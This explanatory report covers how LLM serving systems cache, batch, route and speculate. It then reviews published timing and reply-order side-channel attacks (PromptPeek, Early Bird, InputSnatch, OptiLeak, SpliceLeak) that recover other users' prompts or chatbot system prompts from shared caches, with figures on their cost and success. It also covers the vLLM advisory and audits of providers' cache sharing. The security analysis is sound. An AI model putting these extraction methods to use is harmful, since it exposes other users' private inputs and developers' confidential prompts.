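# Security and monitoring risks created by LLM serving optimizations

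## What does a serving system do to make a language model faster and cheaper?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these models on clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) and sell access to them over the internet. Running a trained model is called inference. A serving system is the software that accepts requests, distributes them across the machines and returns the replies. A tenant is a customer whose requests share machines with other customers' requests.

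GPU time is expensive, so providers try to get as many replies as they can from each machine. Current systems store intermediate results and reuse them for later requests, run many requests together, route requests according to what each machine already holds in memory, and guess several words ahead. Each technique makes the speed or price of a request depend on its content, other tenants' traffic, or both. Most of the security and monitoring problems that researchers have found in LLM serving come from this dependence.

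### The path of a request

A shop's support assistant, for example, sends the model a prompt that starts with the shop's instructions and product manual and ends with a customer's question. The prompt passes through the layers that make up the serving stack: the gateway, router, scheduler, cache manager, inference engine and output stream.

The gateway receives the request, checks the shop's credentials and applies rate limits. Software at or near the gateway also splits the text into tokens, the short words and word fragments that the model works on. The router then chooses a machine, or a group of machines, that runs a copy of the model. There, the scheduler queues the request and selects which requests run next. The cache manager looks for stored results that the request can reuse and reserves memory for new ones. The inference engine runs the model. Some operators attach activation probes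 to the engine, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal states for signs of harmful content. Finally, the output stream turns the output tokens back into text and sends it to the shop.

These boundaries differ between products. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through vLLM, a popular open-source engine, as its code stood in August 2025. In vLLM, the scheduler and the cache manager are parts of the engine, which runs in a loop. In each pass, or step, the engine selects a set of requests, runs the model once over all of them and adds the resulting tokens to each reply. It then checks whether any reply has reached its length limit, an end token or a stop phrase set by the customer. It frees the memory held by finished requests and continues with the rest.

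Most chat products stream their replies, which means the server sends tokens as the model produces them. Two delays therefore matter to a user. Time to first token (TTFT) is the time from when the user sends the request to when the first output token arrives, and inter-token latency is the time between one output token and the next.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Inference has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the reply. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes prefill as compute-bound, meaning that the GPU's arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs. Decode is memory-bound because every step has to load the model's weights and the stored data for each request from GPU memory to compute just one token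 per request, leaving the arithmetic units idle most of that time.

The stored data come from the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. For every token, the model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HIJACKKV*, give the calculation for the newest token as

softmax(q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

where q is the token's query, K and V hold the keys and values of all tokens so far, and d is a scaling factor, the length of a key. The model compares the query with every key and uses the results to weight the values. Keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same while the reply grows, so the engine keeps them in memory instead of recomputing them. This store is the KV cache. With it, a decode step computes a query, key and value for a single token. Without it, the model would have to recompute the keys and values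 of the entire text at every step.

The cache takes up a lot of memory. A model might have 32 layers and eight sets of keys and values per layer, with 128 two-byte numbers in each vector. By Gordic's formula, its cache would take up about 2 megabytes for 16 tokens and about 130 megabytes for a 1,000-token prompt. Memory often limits how many requests a GPU can serve at once. vLLM manages cache memory in fixed-size blocks, by default of 16 tokens, which *GAUSS* (2026) compares to the memory pages of an operating system. When an engine runs out of blocks, it interrupts some requests and frees their memory, and it must later recompute or reload what they lost. As a result, one tenant's reply can stall when other tenants' replies grow long.

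### Prefix caching

The engine can also keep the KV cache after a request ends. If a later prompt begins with the same tokens, the engine reuses their stored keys and values and computes only the rest. This is called prefix caching, and providers sell it as prompt caching. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* that the reuse is exact because each token in the usual type of LLM attends only to earlier tokens. Text after the shared prefix therefore cannot change the prefix's keys and values.

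To find matching text quickly, vLLM gives each block a lookup label. It computes the label with a hash function, which condenses data into a short fingerprint that different data will almost never share. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the hash covers the preceding block's label, the current block's tokens, and any extra values needed to tell blocks apart, such as the fingerprint of an image or a cache salt that restricts who can share the entry. Because each label depends on the one before it, changing the first word of a prompt changes every label, and if two prompts have the same label at their tenth block, their first nine blocks match as well. The engine looks up the labels in order and stops at the first one it cannot find.

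Suppose the support assistant's prompt has 1,000 tokens and shares its first 700 with an earlier prompt. The shared part fills 43 blocks of 16 tokens, so the engine reuses 688 tokens. The 44th block contains the other 12 shared tokens and four new ones. vLLM stores only full blocks, and this block's label matches none in the cache, so the engine computes it from scratch. Prefill therefore covers 312 tokens instead of 1,000.

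A request is a cache hit if its opening tokens are in the cache and a cache miss if the engine must compute them. A hit shortens TTFT but does not speed up decode. Whether a request hits depends on what was sent earlier and how much traffic has arrived since. When a request ends, vLLM moves its blocks to the back of a queue of free memory without erasing them, and new requests take blocks from the front. A cached prefix therefore survives until new requests use up the blocks ahead of it, which can take a long time when traffic is light.

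Commercial providers pass part of the saving on to customers. For recent models, OpenAI's guide to prompt caching lists a minimum of 1,024 tokens and a charge of 1.25 times the normal input price to write a prefix to the cache. Reading it back costs 0.1 times the normal price on most of those models. Sending the same prefix ten times then costs 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the normal price of sending it once, instead of 10 times. Entries last at least 30 minutes by default. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a default lifetime of five minutes, which each use renews, and read prices between 0.025 and 0.1 times the input price. On Claude Fable 5.2, a million input tokens cost $8 at the base rate and $0.20 from the cache. OpenAI also reports the number of cached tokens with each response, so a customer can detect a cache hit from the usage figures as well as from the shorter delay.

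The share of cached work that can be reused depends on the workload. In *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) studied request records from Alibaba's cloud, collected in December 2024 and February 2025. With unlimited cache memory, 62% of the blocks in a consumer chatbot workload and 54% in a business workload could have been reused from an earlier request. These reuse rates are upper limits from one provider, and the study did not cover newer workloads such as reasoning models. In the business workload, 97% of hits came from one-off requests, mainly because customers' programs attach the same instructions to every call. Almost all hits were on text that the same user had sent earlier. OpenAI reports higher rates for two example deployments, about 70% of input tokens for an automated grader and over 90% for an agent that makes many tool calls, though a vendor is likely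 to pick examples that cache well.

Some systems go further and reuse a passage's stored keys and values wherever the passage appears in a prompt. For example, two support prompts might contain the same product page after different introductions, and a prefix cache couldn't reuse the page's keys and values for the second prompt. But a token's keys and values also depend on the text before it, so those reused from another context are only approximate. Zhang and colleagues report that such systems typically recompute 10 to 20% of the stored values to recover accuracy.

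### Caches that store replies

A prefix cache stores the results of earlier computation. OpenAI's holds the key and value tensors, not the prompt's text. The model still generates a new response to every request, so two identical requests can receive different answers.

A response cache stores finished replies. When a request matches an earlier one, the server returns the saved reply without running the model. This saves far more than a prefix hit, but exact repeats are uncommon, so some operators use a semantic cache, which accepts approximate matches. It converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and returns a saved reply if the new request is close enough to an old one. For example, "Can I send these shoes back?" and "What is your returns policy for shoes?" might get the same answer. When tenants share a semantic cache,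 one user may receive a reply the model wrote for someone else, and the operator's similarity threshold determines how often that happens.

### Continuous batching

Each decode step loads all of the model's weights, so it is more efficient to serve many requests with each load. An eight-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter has 16 gigabytes of weights to read per step. That read produces one token for a single request or 64 tokens for a batch of 64, though each added request also requires reading its own KV cache.

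Early serving systems waited for every request in a batch to finish before starting the next batch, so slots freed by short requests sat empty until the longest reply was done. *GAUSS* credits a system named Orca with fixing this through continuous batching, which lets requests join and leave the batch between steps, so the next request in the queue can take a free slot.

The scheduler also caps the work in each step with a token budget. All requests in a step wait for the same forward pass, as *Simulate Before You Scale* points out, so one long prefill delays every other reply in the step. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, read the code and documentation of the main engines and found default budgets from 768 to 16,384 tokens per step. By default, all of these engines admit waiting requests in order of arrival. Some, including vLLM, mix prefill and decode in the same step, while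 SGLang, another open-source engine, runs them in separate steps.

If vLLM has a budget of 2,048 tokens per step and 48 replies are already in progress, each reply takes one token, leaving 2,000 for new prompts. The support assistant's prompt is first in the queue, and a stranger's prompt of 1,500 tokens is second. If the assistant's prompt hits the cache, it uses only 312 tokens, so the stranger's whole prompt fits and the stranger gets a first token at the end of the step. If the assistant's prompt misses, it uses 1,000 tokens, so only 1,000 tokens of the stranger's prompt fit and the other 500 wait for the next step. Splitting a long prompt over several steps is called chunked prefill. The stranger's delay therefore depends on whether the cache held someone else's text. Sun and Xiao observe that a cache hit saves time for every request queued behind it, because these schedulers never idle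 while work is waiting.

### Routing

A large service runs many copies of a model, and a router chooses one for each request. The simplest policy balances load. In the version of vLLM that Gordic describes, each copy, or engine, gets a score equal to four times its number of waiting requests plus its number of running ones, and the request goes to the engine with the lowest score. An engine with two requests waiting and ten running scores 18, so the request would go instead to an engine with none waiting and 15 running, which scores 15.

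Routing requests by load alone works poorly when servers keep prefix caches. OpenAI stores cached states on individual machines, so a request can reuse one only if it reaches a machine that holds the matching entry. OpenAI therefore routes requests partly by load and partly by a hash of the prompt's first tokens, which tends to send similar prompts to the same machine. Above about 15 requests a minute, traffic may spill over to other machines. The router described in *Architecture*, the design of the open-source serving project llm-d, similarly scores servers on live measurements, the cache contents they are likely to hold and the operator's policies.

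NVIDIA's *KV-Aware Routing with the Dynamo Frontend* describes a router that looks for the worker most likely to have the prompt's prefix cached. Engines notify the router whenever they create or remove cache blocks. In NVIDIA's example, the router adds each worker's remaining prefill work to a measure of its current load, giving three workers totals of 8 + 10 = 18, 5 + 5 = 10 and 2 + 9 = 11. The third worker has the best cache match, but the second gets the request because it is less busy and has the lowest total. A change in other tenants' traffic could reverse this choice and turn a cache hit into a miss or a miss into a hit. The router also uses slightly old information, since a worker's state may have changed by the time a request reaches it.

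Operators sometimes run prefill and decode on separate GPUs so that long prompts cannot interrupt replies in progress. The prefill machines then have to send the KV cache over the network to the decode machines.

Other routers choose between models. A service may send easy questions to a small, cheap model and harder ones to a large model, so the choice depends on what the user wrote. *Mind the Delay* (2026) adds waiting time to the decision. Its estimator simulates how each model's scheduler would fill the coming batches and predicts the question's TTFT on that model. Under such a policy, the same question could go to different models depending on how busy the service is.

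### Speculative decoding

Decode leaves arithmetic capacity unused, and speculative decoding uses some of it. A draft mechanism that needs little compute proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single forward pass. This is possible because a model can evaluate a given sequence of tokens in parallel, even though it must generate tokens one at a time.

Suppose the support assistant's reply so far is "You can return", and the draft continues it with the four tokens "the item within 14". The main model accepts "the", "item" and "within", but rejects "14" and replaces it with "30", so one step produces four tokens. If the main model had accepted all four drafted tokens, it would have added a fifth, because the same pass also computes the probabilities for the position after the draft.

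The acceptance rule preserves the main model's output distribution. Let p(x) and d(x) be the probabilities that the main model and the draft give to a token x. The system accepts a proposed x with probability min(1, p(x)/d(x)). For example, if the draft gives a token 0.5 and the main model gives it 0.4, the system accepts it 80% of the time. After a rejection, the system draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − d(x)) and discards any later proposed tokens. Accepted proposals contribute min(p(x), d(x)) to the chance of seeing x, and replacements contribute max(0, p(x) − d(x)), which add up to p(x).

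In practice, small differences remain. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the length of replies to the same prompts varied with batch size, even when the system always picked the most probable token. This also happened with speculation switched off. They attribute the variation to rounding and to the order in which a GPU performs its operations.

The speedup depends on how predictable the text is. Liu and colleagues found that the number of accepted tokens varied within a reply, between requests and between datasets. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) associates less predictable text with shorter runs of accepted tokens. The speedup also depends on load, because a busy GPU has less spare capacity to process guesses that the main model will reject. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, which used grade-school mathematics problems and an eight-billion-parameter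 Llama model, a drafting method named EAGLE raised the speed to 1.73 times normal with a batch of one request, but only 1.21 times with a batch of 128.

Depending on the system, the draft may come from a smaller model, an extra component trained on top of the main one, or plain text matching. One text-matching method finds where the latest few tokens appeared earlier in the same request and proposes whatever followed them there, which works well for edits to existing code. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* also lists suffix decoding, which by default keeps up to 10,000 earlier requests in a global search tree. On a shared server that uses this method, the speed of one user's reply can depend on how closely it resembles text from other users' requests. Streaming the reply makes such differences visible, because the server can send tokens together when the main model accepts them together.

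### Side channels

A side channel is an unintended source of information, such as timing or packet size, that depends on secret data. Cache timing attacks on processors date back about two decades, and Gu and colleagues cite Meltdown and Spectre, two processor attacks from 2018, as infamous examples of what an attacker can learn from the difference between a cache hit and a miss. An LLM service creates similar conditions if tenants share its cache, because the provider wants hits to be faster and cheaper, and the customer who sent the request can measure both.

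An observer could attempt either membership inference or reconstruction this way. Membership inference means learning whether a text the observer already has, such as a standard contract, was recently processed. Reconstruction means recovering text the observer did not already have, usually piece by piece. Reconstruction is much harder. Sun and Xiao note that success at membership inference does not imply success at reconstruction, which also requires the victim's blocks to stay in the cache over many attempts.

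## How can a faster reply reveal what another user typed?

Suppose a law firm asks an LLM service to summarise a draft merger agreement. If tenants share the service's prefix cache, the agreement's keys and values stay in memory after the firm has its summary. A rival who has a copy of the draft can then submit the same text. If the first token arrives sooner than normal for a document of that length, the server has probably reused stored results, which means someone recently sent a prompt that begins with the same text. The rival learns nothing new about the document's contents, but as Song, Pang and colleagues point out in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), knowing that a firm is working on a document can reveal a deal or a lawsuit before it becomes public.

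A fast reply does not identify the sender. It confirms a match only up to the point where the two prompts differ, so the firm's question at the end of its prompt stays hidden. The rival's own request also puts the agreement into the cache, so a second attempt would be fast even if the firm had never sent it.

A cache hit saves very little time per token. Song and colleagues estimate that a seven-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre GPU, needs about 14 billion arithmetic operations to compute one prompt token, which takes 0.045 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. Loading the stored keys and values for that token takes about 0.00035 milliseconds. A hit on a 1,000-token document would save about 45 milliseconds, but a hit on one additional token saves less than 0.05 milliseconds, which ordinary variation in network delay can easily hide. The saving grows with the size of the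 model. On a test server running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a single measurement detected 88% of one-token hits and misclassified 10% of misses as hits. Repeating the measurement improved these figures to 99% and 0.3%.

### Why recovering a text is harder than checking for one

The rival in the example only had to check one text, but an attacker who does not have the text must guess it. The attacker can do this one token at a time, because a prefix cache matches prompts from the beginning and a partial match also saves time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, finding a 20-token text this way takes at most 20 × 100,000 = 2 million guesses, compared with up to 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, for guessing whole texts. An attacker who uses a language model to rank likely continuations needs far fewer, because most tokens in ordinary prose are easy to predict from the ones before.

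This shortcut depends on how finely the cache matches text. SGLang, the engine used in several published attacks, can reuse a match of any length, down to one token. vLLM by default matches text in blocks of 16 tokens, so a guess saves time only if all 16 are right, and the attacker must already know much of the text.

Errors also have worse consequences. If the detector mistakes 10% of misses for hits, 20 wrong guesses at one position produce two false hits on average, and every later guess then builds on a wrong token. At 0.3%, the same 20 guesses produce an average of 0.06 false hits. Reconstruction therefore needs repeated measurements, which means the attacker must send more requests and the victim's entry must survive longer.

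In *I Know What You Asked*, a paper from the February 2025 NDSS security conference, Wu, Zhang and colleagues name three conditions that together make a full attack possible. The server must keep cached entries for as long as memory allows. Clients must be able to tell whether their requests reused an entry, though a yes or no is enough. They must also have wide control over request settings and over how many requests they send.

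### What the laboratory attacks recovered

Wu and colleagues' attack, PromptPeek, relies on the order in which replies come back, so it needs no precise clock. In the version of SGLang that they attacked, the scheduler gave priority to waiting requests with the most opening tokens already in the cache. If one of the attacker's guesses matches the next token of a stored prompt, it moves ahead of the wrong guesses in the queue, and its reply comes back out of turn. *OptiLeak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same signal but trains the model that supplies the guesses.

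The other attacks measure TTFT. Song and colleagues used it to recover a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer puts before every conversation. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) targeted what patients had entered in a medical form in *InputSnatch*. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SpliceLeak, which targets systems that retrieve documents and reuse their cached keys and values anywhere in a prompt.

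| Attack | Signal | What the test assumed | What it recovered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPeek, Wu and colleagues | Order of replies | Longest-prefix-match scheduling | On average 81% of a prompt, with no prior knowledge | 126 to 212 guesses per token |
| Early Bird, Song and colleagues | TTFT | Token-level sharing and access to the victim's chatbot | About 12 tokens on average from the best 100 of 200 system prompts | 111 requests per token |
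| InputSnatch, Zheng and colleagues | TTFT | A form whose fixed wording the attacker knows | The complete input in 12.5% of cases, under practical limits | 1,086 attempts on average |
| OptiLeak, Wang and colleagues | Order of replies | PromptPeek's conditions, plus training text from the victim's field | 90% of financial questions within 1,000 requests | 19 guesses per token |
| SpliceLeak, Sun and colleagues | TTFT | Reuse of cached documents after different openings, and the right token always on a list of 21 | Ten tokens in each of 65 tests | 63 requests per token |

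The attacks can't be ranked by how many requests they need, because the papers count different things. PromptPeek's figures leave out the filler requests that make the change of order visible, and they come from a server with only one other user. Early Bird needed fewer than six guesses per token but had to measure each guess many times.

PromptPeek's results depend heavily on how predictable the victim's text is. When the attacker knew either the template or the user's input, more than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses each. The remaining tokens account for most of the guesses. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. Wu and colleagues found that nouns and words tied to a user's secrets were harder to recover than connecting words, so the attack is often most likely to miss the most sensitive part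 of a prompt. A known template changes this because the attacker only has to guess what fills the blanks. For a fitness prompt with a known template, 60 requests were enough to recover the user's gender, age, weight and height.

The paper's average success rate of 95% for unknown prompts counts partial recoveries. Of 180 prompts from an online marketplace, many with odd symbols and typing errors, PromptPeek recovered 56 in full and 102 in part, and failed on the other 22.

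OptiLeak tests how much a better guessing model helps the attacker. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned small language models on public questions from the victim's field, then trained them further on the tokens the models had found hardest to predict. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company finances, the average number of guesses per token fell from 240.81 to 19.29, a factor of 12.48. This was the best case, because the training and test questions came from the same collection, whose wording is fairly uniform. Ordinary fine-tuning alone had already reduced the number to 20.81. On two sets of medical questions, the same three-billion-parameter model improved by factors of 1.9 and 3.0. Earlier estimates of the effort required were therefore too high for an attacker who knows the victim's field. However, a model trained on financial questions needed 54% more guesses on one of the medical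 sets than a model without any special training.

Early Bird targets a chatbot's system prompt, which is the same for every user. An attacker who uses the chatbot can therefore put the prompt back in the cache whenever it is evicted, whereas attacks on other users' prompts are limited by having to finish before eviction. Even so, Song and colleagues recovered mostly short openings. They recovered individual tokens with a success rate of 89%, but the longest recovery from any of the 200 prompts was 81 tokens, which took 10,260 requests. They attribute this limit to their next-token predictor, which they had trained for only a few hours, rather than to the timing signal. At March 2025 prices, the requests would have cost between 0.1 and 16 cents per recovered token, depending on the service.

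#### Semantic caches

A semantic cache produces a much clearer timing signal, because a hit takes milliseconds while a miss can take several seconds. The attacker does not need to guess the victim's exact words, but a hit shows only that someone asked something similar.

Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could link a named person to a medical condition. Simulated users asked for help in varying words, and the attacker looked for a specific pair, such as Alice and heart disease. The attack detected 81.4% of the true cases with one request and 95.4% with five. The average false positive rate with five requests was 5.6%, but the attack reported a match 15.2% of the time when a user had asked about the right person with a different condition. This error matters most because an attacker could conclude that Alice has heart disease when the user had asked about Alice and diabetes.

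Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test with questions to a legal advice service. Their success rates ranged from 43% for questions about infringement to 100% for three other categories, including traffic accidents. Here too, success meant finding a question close enough in meaning to trigger the cache.

#### Retrieved documents

Many business systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up documents and inserts them into the prompt. An ordinary prefix cache can't reuse these documents when each prompt starts with private text, such as a profile or an earlier conversation. In a timing attack measured by Sun and colleagues, correctly guessing a 300-token document saved 17.68 milliseconds when the text before it also matched, but only 0.06 milliseconds when it did not, which is too little to detect.

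Systems that reuse cached passages anywhere in a prompt reintroduce the timing signal. According to Sun and colleagues, these systems recompute less of a reused document when the text just before it matches the text that preceded the cached copy. SpliceLeak uses this difference to recover private text backwards, starting from the word just before the document.

The reported success rate of 100% needs careful interpretation, because in the 65 tests of token-by-token recovery, Sun and colleagues made sure that the correct token was always among the 21 candidates. These tests show that the timing signal is strong, with a median gap of about 104 milliseconds, but not that an attacker could come up with the right candidates. The researchers acknowledge that free-form questions might need lists of 100 or more. In another 30 tests on each of two models, the attacker knew the template and chose among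 a handful of possible entries. Sun and colleagues attribute the timing gap in their main example of this kind to a prefix mismatch, so ordinary prefix caching may contribute as much to the gap as document reuse does.

SpliceLeak also relies on knowing the length of the hidden text. In its introduction, SpliceLeak claims to determine the length to the exact token, but its profiling of time to first token (TTFT) gives the length only to within about 30 tokens.

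### From the laboratory to a live service

Other users' traffic limits how long a victim's text stays available. Wu and colleagues simulated users who each sent 40 requests every three hours to one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. PromptPeek recovered almost whole prompts with up to about 200 users, and much less when there were more. Together, 200 such users send less than one request a second, a light load for a commercial service. With 200 users, PromptPeek also recovered less text when the memory was reduced below 70 gigabytes.

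Some developments in serving help the attacker. Operators can move old entries to ordinary memory or disk instead of deleting them, and newer models store less data per token. On a Llama 3 model with a compact cache, PromptPeek recovered all 153 prompts of one test set in full, compared with 120 on the older Llama 2 model. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller entries, which let the attacker send more guesses before the victim's text leaves the cache.

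The attacker's guesses take up room in the same cache as the other user's text. InputSnatch gives the best measure of this problem because it tested the attack both with and without practical limits. The target was a medical form with six fields, and the attacker knew the surrounding text. Without limits, the most thorough of four guessing methods recovered the complete input in 49% of cases, but it needed about 503,000 attempts on average, which took nearly 22 hours and would have filled the server's cache 46 times over. When the attack was limited to the available memory, 5,000 requests a minute and five minutes in total (a typical lifetime for a cached prefix at the time), the same method succeeded in 9.5% of cases, and the best of the four in 12.5%. These limits did far less to protect a single common entry in a known place, as recovery of the patient's disease alone fell only from 67.5%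 to 62%.

OpenAI's default minimum cache lifetime of 30 minutes gives an attacker six times as long as Zheng and colleagues allowed. However, the attacker's own entries also last longer, and they can cause false hits when the attacker tests the same text again. Song and colleagues cleared the cache between rounds in the laboratory, but they did not try to force entries out of live systems because this could have disrupted other users. An attacker who does not force entries out has to wait for them to expire.

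Network noise matters less when the text is long. Most of the timing results come from local servers, but Song and colleagues also tested a live service by building a program that summarises documents through DeepSeek's public API. They acted as both victim and attacker. The documents had about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, long enough to make a clear difference in delay even over the internet. The attacker checked each document on a list of 200 once to see whether the victim had uploaded it, and detected 89% of the uploaded documents with a false positive rate of 5%. All users' requests went through the program's single DeepSeek account, so a separate cache for each account would not have prevented the leak.

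This test of membership inference favoured the attacker because the victim had uploaded half of the documents on the list. If the victim had uploaded only one in a hundred, about 15% of the apparent hits would be real at the same error rates. An attacker would learn much more from a short list of documents they had good reason to suspect than from checking thousands at random.

The attacker's requests must also reach a machine that can use the victim's cache. Wu and colleagues ran their experiments locally and did not determine whether this happens in public clouds. Routers that send similar prompts to the same machine make it more likely, but only if the provider lets the two customers share cache entries. Several audits have examined whether providers allow this sharing.

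PromptPeek and OptiLeak also need longest-prefix-match scheduling. Wu and colleagues describe it as SGLang's default, but the engines that Sun and Xiao examined process requests in order of arrival by default. Wang and colleagues argue that their trained guesser would also work with timing measurements, but they tested it only with the order of replies.

Even a successful attacker may not know whose text they have recovered. Zheng and colleagues call this a significant limit on their attack's practical value. This limit does not apply when the prompt contains a name or an account number, or when the attacker knows that only one coworker uses a certain template.

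### The vLLM advisory

In May 2025, the timing difference became an official vulnerability in vLLM, CVE-2025-46570. The entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025), lists the vLLM project's notice on GitHub as the vendor advisory. That notice, *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* (2025), reports that tests found the differences large enough to exploit. It warns that someone who shares a server with the victim could guess at a sensitive prompt or a valuable system prompt and use TTFT to check the guess.

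The copy of the advisory in OSV (2025), an open database of software vulnerabilities, reports how well response times separate hits from misses. With a shared prefix of eight tokens, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen hit would look more like a hit than a randomly chosen miss 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A match of eight tokens implies that the test used smaller blocks than vLLM's default.

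OSV's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025) rates the flaw as low severity, at 2.6 out of 10, and lists version 0.9.0 as the first patched release. The score assumes that an attacker with an ordinary account can work over the network, but that the attack is complex, requires some action by the victim and causes a limited loss of confidentiality. These assumptions fit reconstruction well, since it needed hundreds or thousands of requests and favourable conditions in every laboratory test of unknown prompts. They fit the check for a known long document less well, because Song and colleagues needed only one request for each document on their list.

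## Do commercial services keep their customers' caches apart?

The vLLM advisory concerned software that anyone can install. On a commercial service, the same timing difference leaks information between customers only if the provider lets them share a cache. In 2024 customers could not always look up whether they shared one, so Gu and colleagues designed an audit that uses response times to detect sharing.

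### The 2024 audit

The audit starts by assuming that the provider stores nothing about one user's prompt that could change the TTFT of another user's later prompt. This is the null hypothesis, a default assumption that the data can contradict. If it is true, two sets of response times should look alike. For the first set, the researchers sent prompts of about 5,000 random letters, which no cache could already hold. For the second, one of their accounts sent a random prompt, and another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending.

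They collected 250 response times for each set, in random order so that a busy period would affect both sets equally, and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test finds the delay at which the two sets differ most. If 60% of the second set had arrived within 400 milliseconds but only 20% of the first, the gap D would be 0.4. The test then gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. For two sets of 250, it is roughly

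p ≈ exp(−250·D²)

Gu and colleagues reported caching only if p was below 10⁻⁸, which requires a gap of about 0.27. They used a lower threshold when they ran several tests on one service. False alarms were therefore very unlikely, but the audit could miss a cache that saved little time.

The researchers first tested for caching within one user's account, then between two users in the same organisation, and finally between users in different organisations. They moved to the next stage only if they had found caching at the one before.

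An audit of 17 providers in September and early October 2024 detected caching at eight. Seven of these shared caches between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. Anthropic, the eighth, shared caches only within an organisation, as it had documented. OpenAI shared caches between unrelated customers in text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns text into embeddings, but only within an organisation in its chat model GPT-4o mini. Cache sharing can therefore differ between one provider's models, and the audit covered only one or two models per provider.

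At least eight providers cached prompts, but timing tests can miss caching. DeepSeek's counts of cached tokens confirmed that the researchers had produced cache hits, yet its response times showed no significant difference. The counts also showed that DeepSeek kept users' caches separate.

On most of the services with a detectable cache, a single request from the victim's account was enough to reveal it. The embedding models at OpenAI and Azure needed 25, perhaps because requests went to several servers with separate caches. Gu and colleagues could not practically reconstruct prompts from these signals, because they could not reliably detect one additional matching token and their own guesses entered the cache. They established only membership inference, in which an attacker tests whether a long, known prompt is in the cache.

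Response times also showed cache hits on prompts that differed only in their endings, which implied that OpenAI's embedding model was a decoder-only transformer, the design used in chat models. OpenAI had not published this.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publication. At least five providers made changes, such as ending global cache sharing or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper appeared.

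### What providers document now

OpenAI has said since it announced prompt caching that it does not share caches between organisations. It also states that a request cannot reuse a cache entry from another processing region.

Anthropic never shares caches between organisations. On its own API, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry, it also keeps separate caches for each workspace, the unit into which an organisation can divide its projects and keys. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud, caches are separate only between organisations. A company that relies on workspaces to keep two departments' caches apart would lose that separation by moving to Bedrock.

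According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, cached data for Gemini models stays within the customer's project. Google Cloud deletes the data within 24 hours and lets customers turn caching off. For some models, it moves cached keys and values to encrypted storage when memory runs out, and these also stay within the project. Customers can disable this storage separately.

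Two of the seven providers that shared caches globally in 2024 now document narrower sharing. Deep Infra documents separate caches for each model and account. Fireworks keeps a separate cache for each account on its serverless service, where many customers use the same machines, according to its page on prompt caching. A dedicated deployment, which one customer rents, has a single cache for all requests by default. Fireworks acknowledges a minor risk of timing attacks there, because the customer's own product may have many users. The customer can add an isolation key to requests, and requests with different keys never share cache entries.

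Providers draw all of these boundaries between their own customers. They assume that users within one organisation, project or account belong to one trust domain, meaning that they accept what they may learn about one another's requests. This assumption fails when a company resells access to strangers through its account.

### One account, many customers

A relay forwards its customers' requests to model providers, giving customers a single bill and one interface to many models. Each customer has a separate key and balance at the relay, but the relay often sends everyone's requests to the provider under its own credentials. The provider then treats these requests as coming from one organisation and, as documented, lets them share a cache.

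Fahey's *CacheProbe* (2026) tested this on OpenRouter, a relay that offers models from many providers. In November and December 2025, Fahey compared three ways of reaching OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks: directly, through OpenRouter's default credentials, and through OpenRouter with each customer's own provider key. Each test used 250 pairs of requests and one model per provider. Fahey used Gu and colleagues' timing threshold and added a second signal, the number of cached tokens that some providers report with their responses.

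The number of cached tokens is usually much easier to interpret than a delay, because network noise does not affect it. If the service marks 3,900 tokens of a new, random 4,000-token prompt as cached, someone else's request must have put them in the cache.

| Provider | Two accounts, called directly | Two accounts, OpenRouter's credentials | Two accounts, customers' own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Sharing detected from timing (p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵) | No sharing detected |
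| Groq | No sharing detected | Every reported count showed a hit; timing not significant (p = 0.002) | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | 4.8% of requests showed a hit; timing not significant (p = 0.61) | No sharing detected |

The evidence of cache sharing at OpenAI is weak. About 12 of 250 requests (4.8%) had a reported cache hit, whereas Fahey's own rule for detecting caching from token counts required hits on more than half. But the prompts were random, so two accounts could not have sent the same text by coincidence, and even 12 hits mean some sharing took place.

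For Groq, timing and token counts disagreed. When one account called Groq directly, the counts confirmed that caching worked, but the supposed hits took 0.77 seconds on average and the misses 0.46. Through OpenRouter, the counts showed a hit every time, while the timing test's p-value stayed far above the threshold. An audit based on delay alone could have missed the caching on this route. Fahey gives a range of 0.13 to 0.69 for the p-values of direct calls from two accounts, but the paper's table lists 0.008 for Groq. That value is still far above 10⁻⁸, and none of those responses reported cached tokens from the other account.

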